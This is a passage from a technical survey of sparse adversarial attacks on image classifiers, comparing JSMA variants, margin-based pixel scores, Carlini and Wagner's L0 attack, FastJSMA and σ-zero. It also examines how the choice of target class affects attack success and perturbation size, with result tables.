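*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) keeps the logit derivatives but weights each rival class by its probability. Its example is an image with probabilities of 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2, 0.01 for class 3 and 0 for all others. If class 2 is the target, the original score counts every rival equally. But the attacker should mostly care about class 1, which can lose up to 0.5, because class 3 can lose only 0.01 and the other classes can't fall any further.

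Their weighted JSMA changes only β:

β = sum over all rivals k of F_k × Z_k′

The sign tests and the multiplication by α = Z_t′ stay the same. Combey and colleagues justify the weights with the derivative of log F_t, which they write as (1 − F_t) × Z_t′ minus the weighted β. If α is positive and the weighted β is negative, the target's probability must rise when the attacker brightens the pixel slightly. The original tests don't guarantee this, as the imaginary fifth pixel shows. Its weighted β is about 0.84 × 3 − 0.04 × 6 = 2.3, which is positive, so the pixel scores zero with the weights.

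The score still changes under a common shift in the logits because it multiplies α and β. If the target's rate is 3 and both rivals' rates are 0, the weighted β is zero however likely the rivals are, so the score is also zero. Combey and colleagues start from an exact formula that such shifts don't affect, but they lose this property when they replace the difference in the formula with a product.

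Taylor JSMA, from the same paper, also accounts for how much brighter a pixel can get. It multiplies each derivative by 1 − x, where x is the pixel's current brightness. A single pixel's score contains this factor twice, once in α and once in β. A pixel with a brightness of 0.9 therefore gets 1% of the score of a black pixel with the same derivatives, even though its brightness can still increase by a tenth as much.

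Combey and colleagues tested the attacks on all test images that their networks classified correctly, trying every wrong class as the target. All three attacks used pairs, full steps and a limit of 56 rounds. The averages include only successful attempts, and on CIFAR-10 they count colour values.

| | MNIST: success | MNIST: values changed | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
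| Original JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

Most of the improvement comes from the probability weights. Weighted JSMA and Taylor JSMA also finished sooner than the original attack because they needed fewer rounds. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one by one took 3,964 seconds with the original attack, 3,092 with weighted JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA. In batches of 1,000, all three took about 250 seconds, since a batch runs until its slowest image is finished.

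The size of the gain depends on the network. The original JSMA had a 97% success rate in Papernot and colleagues' experiment, about ten points higher than in Combey and colleagues' main results. On the first 1,000 test images with a second, slightly less accurate network, Combey and colleagues got 96.7% with the original JSMA and more than 99.5% with each of their own attacks. The gain was therefore about 3 points on this network, compared with about 10 on the first. They chose the first network for the main results partly because it showed a larger advantage for their attacks.

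The three attacks ranked in the same order on networks that Combey and colleagues had retrained with 20,000 altered digits. On these networks, the original JSMA succeeded in 76% to 78% of attempts and Taylor JSMA in 85% to 92%.

### Attacks without a fixed target or direction

Weights matter less if the attacker will accept any wrong class. Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted JSMA aims to lower the source class's output instead of raising a target's, and it stops at any wrong label. When brightening pixels, it looks for pairs that lower the source class's output and raise the total output of the other classes, and it scores each pair by multiplying the two effects. If the outputs are probabilities, this score again depends only on the source class's derivative.

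Their maximal JSMA, the variant behind the step-size results in the previous section, also chooses whether to brighten or darken pixels. In each round, it computes scores for raising each possible target class and for lowering the source class, both by brightening and by darkening, and makes the highest-scoring change. The target can therefore differ from one round to the next. The method keeps a record of earlier changes so that it doesn't alternately brighten and darken the same pixel.

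The table below gives the average number of values changed on Wiyatno and Xu's networks distilled at T = 1, which behave much like ordinary networks. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing. The targeted and non-targeted attacks brighten pixels. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, easiest class, probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
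| Non-targeted, probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal, probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Targeted, easiest class, logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted, logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal, logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

When the score uses probabilities, giving up the choice of target adds one to three changes, but it saves a lot of computation because finding the easiest class means attacking every wrong class on each image. The maximal attack changed the fewest values on MNIST but the most on CIFAR-10. Picking the highest score in each round doesn't guarantee the fewest changes, especially if the attack starts towards one class and later switches to another.

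Using logits hurts the targeted attack far more than the non-targeted one, probably because the two scores weight the source class differently. The source class holds most of the probability, but it is only one of nine equal terms in the targeted score's β, while it alone determines one of the two factors in the non-targeted score.

Combey and colleagues also applied their weights to these attacks and tested them on 1,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Probability weights raised the non-targeted attack's success rate from 91.35% to 95.31% and cut the average number of changes from 20.66 to 17.63. The Taylor version succeeded 96.87% of the time, with an average of 15.86 changes. For the maximal attack, the weights raised success from 98.44% to 99.37% and cut the changes from 18.99 to 15.52. The Taylor version of the non-targeted attack also ran more than five times as fast as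 the unweighted one. Fewer rounds would explain a speed-up of at most about 1.5 times, so most of the difference probably comes from the code.

### Ranking by the margin

The simplest way to emphasise the leading rival is to ignore the others and rank pixels by the derivative of the margin, which is the target's logit minus the largest rival logit. The attack succeeds when the margin becomes positive. Its derivative is Z_t′ − Z_r′, where t is the target and r is the leading rival, so a shift common to all logits cancels and unlikely classes don't affect the score.

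The scores below are for brightening three pixels in the cat photograph, with dog as the target. The probability row omits the common factor F_t, and a negative score means that brightening the pixel would hurt the attack.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Imaginary fifth pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates for cat, dog, fox | 0.5, 1.0, −0.5 | −3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 3.0, 1.0, −6.0 |
| JSMA with logits | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
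| Weighted JSMA | 0 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Probability derivative | 0.5 | 4.2 | −1.4 |
| Margin derivative | 0.5 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

Only the probability and margin rows show that pixel 1 helps. These rows are similar because cat holds most of the probability. In general, the probability ranking approaches the margin ranking as one rival becomes dominant. The temperature T in Carlini and Wagner's repaired attack controls how much the leading rival dominates. A very low T gives weight only to that rival, while a very high T weights all classes equally.

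The margin works poorly when two rivals are nearly tied. Suppose they have probabilities of 49% and 48%, and a pixel lowers the first at a rate of 3, raises the second at a rate of 3 and doesn't affect the target. The margin derivative is 3, but brightening the pixel would put the second rival in the lead. The probability version counts both effects, which nearly cancel, so its derivative is only 0.03. An attack that recomputes its scores every round will account for the new leader, but by then it has already used the pixel.

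Carlini and Wagner favoured the logit margin after comparing seven objectives for an attack that minimises the L2 distance. On MNIST with random targets, the logit margin succeeded every time, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded in 44% to 74% of attempts, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within range. During the attack, the target's logit changes almost linearly, but its probability barely moves at first and then jumps, so an optimiser that balances progress against the size of the change can't use one fixed weight throughout. A pixel ranking doesn't have this problem, because the small factor F_t is the same for all pixels in a given round. The experiment therefore doesn't show that margins also rank pixels better.

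*GreedyFool* (2020) uses Carlini and Wagner's margin to choose pixels. It recomputes the derivatives in every round, as JSMA does, but combines them with a map of how visible a change to each pixel would be. Its attack is untargeted, so its margin compares the correct class with the strongest other class.

### Newer scores

Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the margin but relies less on the ranking. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the pixels once by the margin's derivative on a surrogate model. It then visits the pixels in this order, queries the real classifier with all eight combinations of the most extreme allowed colour changes to each pixel, and keeps the one that reduces the margin most. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. The score determines only the order of the pixels, because the colour changes are chosen using the classifier's outputs. Ordering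 the pixels with an adversarially trained surrogate worked better than using an ordinary surrogate or a random order.

*Fast LapSum* (2026), which introduces a fast method for selecting the largest items in a long list, includes an attack that learns its pixel scores. Each pixel starts with a nearly random score, and the attack changes the K pixels with the highest scores. It then adjusts all the scores and the replacement colours to reduce the margin, for up to 500 steps. Because each pixel is either selected or not, the attack uses a smooth approximation of the selection to calculate the adjustments. Unlike JSMA, it can drop a pixel that turns out to be a poor choice.

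*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* scores each unchanged pixel by the largest drop in the margin that its derivatives predict. For each of the pixel's three colour values, it multiplies the size of the derivative by how far the value can still move in the direction that lowers the margin, then adds the products. The score covers both brightening and darkening, and it counts the remaining room once, whereas Taylor JSMA counts it twice.

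Even this score is unreliable for the highest-ranked pixels. On two ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, changing the top 0.1% of pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the largest derivatives were also those whose derivatives changed most during a full step. Interactions between pixels seem to matter much less. The summed effects of changing one pixel and restoring another, each measured separately, had correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both.

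The attack therefore picks pixels at random, with only a moderate preference for high scores. In tests on ImageNet, 7.4% and 7.8% of the images were still classified correctly when the attack followed the ranking loosely, compared with 13.0% and 11.0% when it followed the ranking closely.

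## How does saliency ranking compare with other ways of changing few pixels?

JSMA starts from an unaltered image and adds pixels to the set it changes until the classifier gives the target class. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with every pixel free to change and removes pixels from that set until it can no longer produce the target class. With a random wrong class as the target, the L0 attack succeeded every time and changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. In the same tests, the better version of JSMA for each dataset changed an average of 45 pixels on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10.

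### Removing pixels instead of adding them

The shrinking attack relies on Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that makes the margin positive. It runs as follows:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still free.
2. At the resulting adversarial image, compute the derivative of the margin for each free pixel.
3. Multiply each derivative by the change that the L2 attack made to that pixel. The product estimates how much of the progress came from the pixel.
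4. Return the pixel with the smallest product to its original value and keep it there.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last image that worked.

Taken literally, Carlini and Wagner's published formula would remove the most useful pixel. It chooses the minimum product, but they take the derivative of a quantity that falls as the attack progresses, so a useful change gives a negative product. They explain the product as the amount of progress, which gives the rule in steps 3 and 4. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the same product to choose which pixels to restore, with the minus sign written out.

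Carlini and Wagner found that a simpler rule, removing the pixel that changed least, left 1.5 times as many altered pixels as the product rule. On an exactly linear classifier the two rules would mostly agree, because the smallest L2 change alters each pixel in proportion to its derivative. They differ when a pixel reaches the limit of its brightness range. Suppose one pixel rises by 0.1 and the margin grows at a rate of 1. Another has a rate of 5 but can rise by only 0.05, because its brightness is already 0.95. The first adds 0.1 to the margin and the second adds 0.25, so the product rule removes the first pixel, while the simpler rule removes the second.

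Carlini and Wagner's attack differs from JSMA in other ways besides shrinking the set of pixels. After each removal, the L2 attack readjusts all the remaining pixels, can brighten some and darken others, and can stop at any shade between black and white. It also uses the margin instead of the sum over all rivals. Carlini and Wagner did not test these changes separately, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from shrinking the set instead of growing it.

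Some independent evidence supports removal. On ImageNet, derivatives predict the effect of restoring a pixel better than the effect of adding one (see the section on ranking pixels). *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that, on four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, restoring pixels with low products reduced the margin by 35% to 37% less than restoring random ones did. The products were less informative on CIFAR-10, where their rank correlation with the true effect was at most 0.25 on seven of twelve networks.

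Successful images from the shrinking attack also look different from JSMA's. Starting from a black image, JSMA produced recognisable versions of four digits. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, none of the digits were recognisable. Much of the visible shape in JSMA's images was therefore unnecessary for the network to assign the class.

On ImageNet, the attack reached a random target for every image and changed an average of 410 pixels, or about 0.5% of the picture. Carlini and Wagner describe it as the first published attack to achieve targeted misclassification on that dataset. It took two to ten times as long as their version of JSMA, which they had optimised to run 50 times faster. Each run of the L2 attack starts from the previous solution to save time, since removing one pixel usually changes the solution only a little.

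### What makes JSMA slow

The same ImageNet comparison lists a success rate of 0% for both versions of JSMA. Carlini and Wagner judged that the attack required too much computation to run there, so they recorded it as failing on every image. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the saliency score works on photographs.

The derivatives are not the main obstacle, because two backward passes through the network are enough for any number of classes. Each pass computes the derivatives of one number with respect to all the pixels. A full Jacobian takes one pass per class, or 1,000 passes for an ImageNet classifier, and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) counts this as part of the computation JSMA requires. But the score needs only α and β. One pass gives α, and the other gives the derivative of the sum of all logits. Subtracting α from that gives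 β. For pixel 2 of the cat photograph, the three logit derivatives add up to 0.5, and subtracting dog's 2.0 gives the β of −1.5 found earlier.

Weighted JSMA needs only two passes. One can take the derivative of the weighted sum of logits, with the current class probabilities as fixed weights, and the other gives the target's derivative.

The search over pairs becomes unmanageable for large images because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of inputs. For a 299×299 colour image, Carlini and Wagner estimate 2^36 steps per round, or about 70 billion, which counts each pair twice. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same search is about 7,600 times smaller.

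Carlini and Wagner also tried JSMA without pairing pixels. They report that success "falls off dramatically" but give no figure. This fits the earlier finding that few single pixels pass both of JSMA's sign tests.

Not every version of JSMA is necessarily too slow for ImageNet. The version that uses probabilities needs no pair search, and an implementation that uses logits can still rule out many pairs in advance. If two pixels both have a higher α and a lower β than a third, then any pair containing the third would score higher with at least one of those two in its place. The search can therefore skip any pixel that has two such competitors.

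### FastJSMA

Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, replace both the Jacobian and the pair search. Their attack is untargeted and succeeds when the classifier leaves the class it originally predicted. It computes two gradients, each a list with one derivative per pixel, by comparing the network's current outputs with an artificial set of desired outputs:

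- For the suppression gradient, the desired output is 1 lower for the source class and √N higher for one other class that the attack is trying, where N is the number of classes.
- For the excitation gradient, the desired output is 1 lower for the source class and 1 higher for every other class.

If the loss that compares the two sets of outputs is the squared error, the suppression gradient is proportional to s′ − √N × a′, where s′ is the derivative of the source class's output and a′ is that of the class being tried. With the same loss, the excitation gradient is proportional to s′ minus the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs. The attack scales both gradients to the same average size, multiplies the suppression gradient by N and adds the two. It then discards pixels whose combined value falls below a threshold, and changes the highest-ranked pixels one at a time.

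The attack also targets the network's highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with one run for each, and stops as soon as the network gives any wrong label. If every run fails, it runs once more without favouring a class.

#### Is it equivalent to JSMA?

FastJSMA adds two effects that JSMA multiplies, so the two formulations are not equivalent in general, although Gao and colleagues call theirs "mathematically equivalent" to JSMA's. Suppose brightening one pixel changes the source class's output at a rate of −4 and the other classes' total at a rate of 4, while the rates for a second pixel are −7 and 1. Non-targeted JSMA scores the pixels 16 and 7 and picks the first. FastJSMA without a favoured class gives both an excitation gradient of −8 and ranks the second higher because its suppression gradient is larger. FastJSMA also has no sign tests, so it can choose a pixel that lowers the outputs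 of all the classes.

The rankings agree if the outputs are probabilities and the attack doesn't favour a class, because both methods then rank pixels by the source class's derivative alone and the excitation gradient adds no information. They no longer agree if the attack favours a class. FastJSMA is better described as a score that takes less computation and happens to perform about as well.

#### Success and running time

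Gao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks, a common design for classifying photographs, and allowed changes to eight pixels on the two CIFAR datasets. Times are in microseconds per image.

| | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: time | CIFAR-100: success | CIFAR-100: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 |
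| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 |

FastJSMA matched non-targeted JSMA while taking only 2.9% of its running time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100. Weighted JSMA succeeded most often on both datasets and had the smallest average L2 distance. On ImageNet, FastJSMA succeeded on 54.89% of images with 196 altered pixels, compared with 2.97% for random pixels. The other two attacks ran out of memory because a table of all pairs of values in a 224×224 colour image would take about 90 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and the graphics card had 24.

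The paper describes both limits as 0.78% of the pixels. That is correct for the eight-pixel limit on CIFAR images, but the 196-pixel limit on ImageNet is only 0.39% of a 224×224 image, so the ImageNet test was stricter than intended.

Much of FastJSMA's success comes from trying several classes. On CIFAR-10, raising the maximum number of classes from 1 to 10 increased the success rate from 35.2% to 44.7% and the time from 314 to 417 microseconds. With only one class to try, FastJSMA would have done clearly worse than non-targeted JSMA, which didn't get repeated attempts. FastJSMA is fast enough to make the extra attempts practical, but the similar success rates don't mean that the pixels chosen using the two scores are equally good.

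Gao and colleagues also conclude that lowering the source class matters more than raising the others, because the suppression gradient alone succeeded on 35.75% of images and the excitation gradient alone on 30.66%. But this comparison doesn't separate the two effects, because the suppression gradient also raises the class being tried, with a weight of about 3 on CIFAR-10, and the excitation gradient also lowers the source class.

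#### Do images that were already wrong count?

The success rates could be too high if they include images that the network misclassified before the attack. Gao and colleagues used complete test sets and divided by all the images in them, without saying that they left any out. The random baseline suggests that misclassified images did not automatically count as successes. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 76.52% for a standard ImageNet ResNet-18, so about 23% of images are misclassified before any attack. If these had counted as successes, random changes should have scored about 23%, but they scored 2.97%.

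Images the network already misclassified therefore don't seem to count as successes automatically. Some may still be in the total, because an attack that moves a misclassified image to a different class, even the correct one, meets the paper's definition of success. If the total excluded these images, FastJSMA would have fooled the network on about 72% of the images it originally got right, instead of 55%, assuming the same accuracy.

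### Testing the saliency map as a separate part

Papernot and colleagues expected that other saliency maps were possible and that the choice of map could strongly affect how much of an image the attack has to change. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this by splitting well-known attacks into components and recombining them into 576 attacks, using four loss functions, three saliency maps, three distance measures, four optimisers and two optional steps.

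The attacks could use a version of JSMA's map, a map based on DeepFool, which estimates the nearest class boundary as if the classifier were linear, or no map. An attack without a map still ranks pixels, but directly by the derivative of its loss. The comparison is therefore between JSMA's way of combining derivatives and simpler ways.

On MNIST, 34% of the L0 attacks brought the network's accuracy below 1%. JSMA needed to change 17% of the pixels to do so, compared with 10% for the best attack, and ranked about 30th of 192 attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues write that JSMA was "held back by its saliency map", and that using DeepFool's map or no map was almost always better. Across all their experiments, attacks without a map did better in 131 of the 187 statistically significant comparisons with attacks that used one.

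These results don't settle how good Papernot and colleagues' targeted score is. Sheatsley and colleagues changed the map to ignore the target class and to allow both increases and decreases in pixel values. Their L0 attacks also change one pixel at a time, so they leave out the pixel pairs that JSMA uses to avoid applying its strict sign conditions to single pixels. The 187 comparisons also cover several distance measures and data other than images, such as network traffic and malware.

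The paper's advice on DeepFool's map is inconsistent too. Sheatsley and colleagues report that it nearly always improved on JSMA's map on MNIST, but then say that JSMA's map is likely to do better for L0 attacks on the same dataset. The evidence against using any map is more consistent. On CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, attacks with no map beat those with JSMA's map in 79% of paired comparisons.

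The researchers left out targeted attacks because choosing a target class needs a reason specific to the application, and because some classes are harder to reach than others. They expect the attacks to rank much the same when given targets, but did not test this.

### Sparse attacks since 2024

More recent attacks that change few pixels, known as sparse attacks, mostly avoid fixing a ranking early. σ-zero, the attack that Cinà and colleagues introduced, replaces the count of altered values with a smooth formula that an optimiser can work with:

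count ≈ sum over all values of δ² / (δ² + 0.001)

A change of 0.5 adds almost 1 to this sum, while a change of 0.01 adds only about 0.09. The attack adjusts the whole image to lower both the margin of the correct class and this approximate count. After each step, it resets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise, so a reset value can change again later.

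The threshold is essential for keeping the number of changes small. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values. With only the smooth formula and none of the attack's other refinements, the median was 3,004, because the optimiser made tiny changes almost everywhere.

Cinà and colleagues did not compare σ-zero with JSMA, but their ImageNet tests allow a rough comparison. Against a standard ResNet-18, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of 1,000 images with at most 100 altered colour values and on all of them with at most 150. These figures count images the network already misclassified as successes, but the 100% rate means that the attack also fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly. FastJSMA's 54.89% with 196 pixels is far lower, although the two teams may have used differently trained copies of the network.

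Two other attacks search within a fixed number of pixels. Sparse-RS swaps randomly chosen pixels in and out without using derivatives, gives each new one a random extreme colour, and keeps the swap only if the loss falls. Sparse-PGD uses derivatives to adjust both the selection of pixels and their colours, and accepts every step. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, σ-zero matched or beat these attacks and an older gradient attack in 17 of 18 settings.

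*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a less favourable result for σ-zero. On CIFAR-10 networks from a public benchmark, σ-zero failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-RS with two versions of Sparse-PGD. Two differences between the tests could explain this. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values separately and ran most attacks for 1,000 steps, while the later paper counted whole pixels and gave each attack in the combination up to 10,000 steps.

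Combining the attacks is useful because they do poorly on different networks. On two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, that attack failed on 75% to 84% of images, compared with 35% to 61% for Sparse-RS. On one ImageNet network, Sparse-PGD did better, failing on 30.5% of images compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

A simple model in the same paper shows why checking each step matters when derivatives are misleading. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 would help the attack. The attacker may change 20 and needs at least 10 of the helpful ones. An attack that picks pixels at random and accepts every new selection succeeds about once in 70 million tries. One that swaps single pixels at random and keeps only swaps that help needs about 300 steps on average. JSMA falls between the two because it uses derivatives to choose pixels but doesn't check whether each change helps.

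The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, does check each swap. In 17 of 18 settings, it beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it, using less than half the computation that sparse-AutoAttack can need. Derivatives were most useful for deciding whether to raise or lower each colour value. On the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks, they identified the best of the eight extreme colours for a pixel in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

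All of these comparisons are untargeted, so they may understate how much the attacks differ when the target is chosen. In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 results, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as the shrinking attack for the easiest target and about six times as many for the hardest. Some newer methods also accept a target. The one in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) minimises the loss for a fixed target class plus penalties on the number and intensity of the changes. To run it without a fixed target, the attacker targets the most probable wrong class at each step.

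## How much do success rate and perturbation size depend on the target class?

Some wrong classes are much harder to reach than others from a given image. When Papernot and colleagues first ran JSMA on one image of each digit, the easiest of the 90 attacks changed a single pair of pixels (0.26% of the image), and the hardest changed 108 pixels (13.78%). An experiment's results therefore depend on which targets the researchers picked.

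### Ways of picking a target

Six rules are common.

| Target | How to find it | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw one of the wrong classes | The average difficulty of a wrong class |
| Easiest | Attack every wrong class and keep the smallest change | The distance to the nearest wrong class, as in an untargeted attack |
| Hardest | Attack every wrong class and keep the largest change | The change that would be enough for any target |
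| Second-ranked | Take the highest-scoring class after the source class | A quick guess at the easiest target |
| Least-likely | Take the lowest-scoring class | A quick guess at the hardest target |
| Next label | Add one to the number of the correct class | The difficulty of one arbitrary target per source class |

Carlini and Wagner used the first three and called them the average, best and worst case for the attacker. The result for the hardest target is the most likely to be too high, because this rule keeps the largest of several results, even if it is largest only because the search went badly and not because the class was far away.

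Finding the easiest and hardest targets takes nine attacks per image on MNIST but 999 on ImageNet, so Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 randomly chosen classes there. A sample of that size includes the easiest class for only about one image in ten, and the hardest class equally rarely, so sampling makes the gap between the easiest and hardest targets look smaller than it is.

The second-ranked and least-likely rules need only one attack each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an attack that targets the least-likely class to produce more interesting mistakes. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often just change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. The least-likely class is usually very different from the true one, such as an airplane for an image of a dog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) says that the second-ranked class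 is usually the easiest target.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used both the next label and the least-likely class as targets. On MNIST, the next-label rule targets 1 for images of 0, 2 for images of 1, and so on, wrapping from 9 to 0, so it covers only 10 of the 90 source-target pairs. The rule is easy to reproduce but not neutral. For example, ImageNet lists many dog breeds consecutively, so the next label is often a similar animal.

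### Easiest, average and hardest targets

Carlini and Wagner built three attacks, one for each measure of perturbation size. All three succeeded on every target tried, so the choice of target affected only the size of the perturbation. "Average" in the table means a random target.

| | Easiest | Average | Hardest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
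| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

On all three datasets, choosing a harder target class increases the number of changed pixels the most and the L∞ distance the least. On ImageNet, the hardest target requires changing about 108 times as many pixels as the easiest, but the largest change to any pixel is only 2.5 times as big.

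Part of this difference comes from how the measures work. On an exactly linear classifier, an attack can close twice the gap between two logits by doubling every pixel change, which doubles both L2 and L∞, as long as no pixel reaches its limit. An attack that minimises the number of pixels has usually pushed its pixels to the limit already, so it has to add new ones, which are less useful than those it has already changed. Suppose the four best pixels can reduce the gap by 4, 2, 1 and 1. Closing a gap of 4 then takes one pixel, but closing a gap of 8 takes all four.

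Rounding also makes the L∞ gap between easy and hard targets on ImageNet look smaller. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to the 256 levels that image files use for each colour value, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.004. The easiest attacks are at this minimum. Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an image any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes a value by one level. Their averages don't support this for every target, since a random target took about 1.5 levels and the hardest about 2.5.

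Carlini and Wagner's figure of 5,200 pixels on ImageNet is probably an average for the hardest of 100 sampled target classes, and a few extreme images may have raised it. Their text describes the target this way, but their table labels the column "Least Likely" and the easiest column "Untargeted". Other experiments fit the text better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that, with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on the same network design, Inception v3, the least-likely class took only 6% more change than a random one. In Carlini and Wagner's results, the hardest column is 2.3 times the average. Xu and colleagues ran the L0 attack on a different ImageNet network and reached the least-likely class by changing about 0.5% of the pixels, or roughly 250.

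### Second-ranked and least-likely targets

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares second-ranked, random and least-likely targets on the same images. The comparison uses Carlini and Wagner's attack on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, leaving out images that the network had already misclassified. Every attack succeeded, and the table gives the average L2 size of the changes to the images.

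| | Second-ranked | Random | Least-likely | Least-likely ÷ second-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven-layer network | 1.504 | 2.005 | 2.377 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | 0.188 | 0.372 | 0.836 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.628 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.603 | 0.837 | 4.4 |

On ImageNet, a random target required a perturbation two to three times as large as the second-ranked class did, but the least-likely class required only 6% to 39% more than a random one. Most of the increase therefore comes from targeting a random class instead of the second-ranked one. On another CIFAR network, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) reports average perturbation sizes of 0.101 for the second-ranked class and 0.310 for the least-likely, a ratio of about three.

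Some of the extra perturbation measured for unlikely target classes can come from the attack itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that, on a defensively distilled CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced perturbations with an average L2 size of 0.296 for the second-ranked class and 2.065 for the least likely class, a sevenfold increase. But an iterative attack designed to keep L∞ small reached the same least-likely targets with an average L2 size of 1.540, so Carlini and Wagner's attack missed smaller perturbations on at least some of the images.

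Differences between target classes can also go undetected if the smallest perturbation limit tested is too large. The same iterative attack tried only a few preset limits, starting at 0.01. On MobileNet, its average L∞ perturbation size was 0.010 for all three kinds of target, so the results don't show whether the second-ranked class needed less.

### How the penalty varies between attacks

In Carlini and Wagner's tests, both versions of JSMA needed more changes on average than the L0 attack to reach hard targets.

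| | Easiest | Average | Hardest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, JSMA with probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 5.9 |
| MNIST, JSMA with logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA with logits | 20 | 58 | 150 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA with probabilities | 25 | 110 | 240 | 9.6 |

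JSMA never restores a pixel it has changed, so a longer attack can accumulate more unnecessary changes. Perturbation size therefore probably overstates the distance to a hard class.

When the number of pixels is limited, attacks on targets that need more pixels succeed less often. The logit version changed an average of 180 pixels for the hardest digit, well above the 112 that Papernot and colleagues allowed, so many of these attacks would have failed under their limit. On their own network, however, only 2.9% of all attempts failed. With nine attempts per image, that is about 0.26 failures per image, so the attack reached all nine wrong digits for at least 74% of the images.

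The success of a weak attack depends strongly on the target class, even with no limit on perturbation size. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, brightening or darkening it according to the sign of the loss derivative. Carlini and Wagner tried many step sizes and counted a success if any of them worked. The iterative version takes many small steps.

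| Success rate | Easiest | Average | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet, one step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| MNIST, many steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, many steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, many steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |

So nearly all the classes that the one-step attack missed could be reached. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern on 18 ImageNet networks. With random targets, the one-step attack succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting, and larger steps lowered the success rate. Ten steps were enough for a high success rate on every network. The paper reports similar conclusions for the least-likely class.

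### Class pairs on handwritten digits

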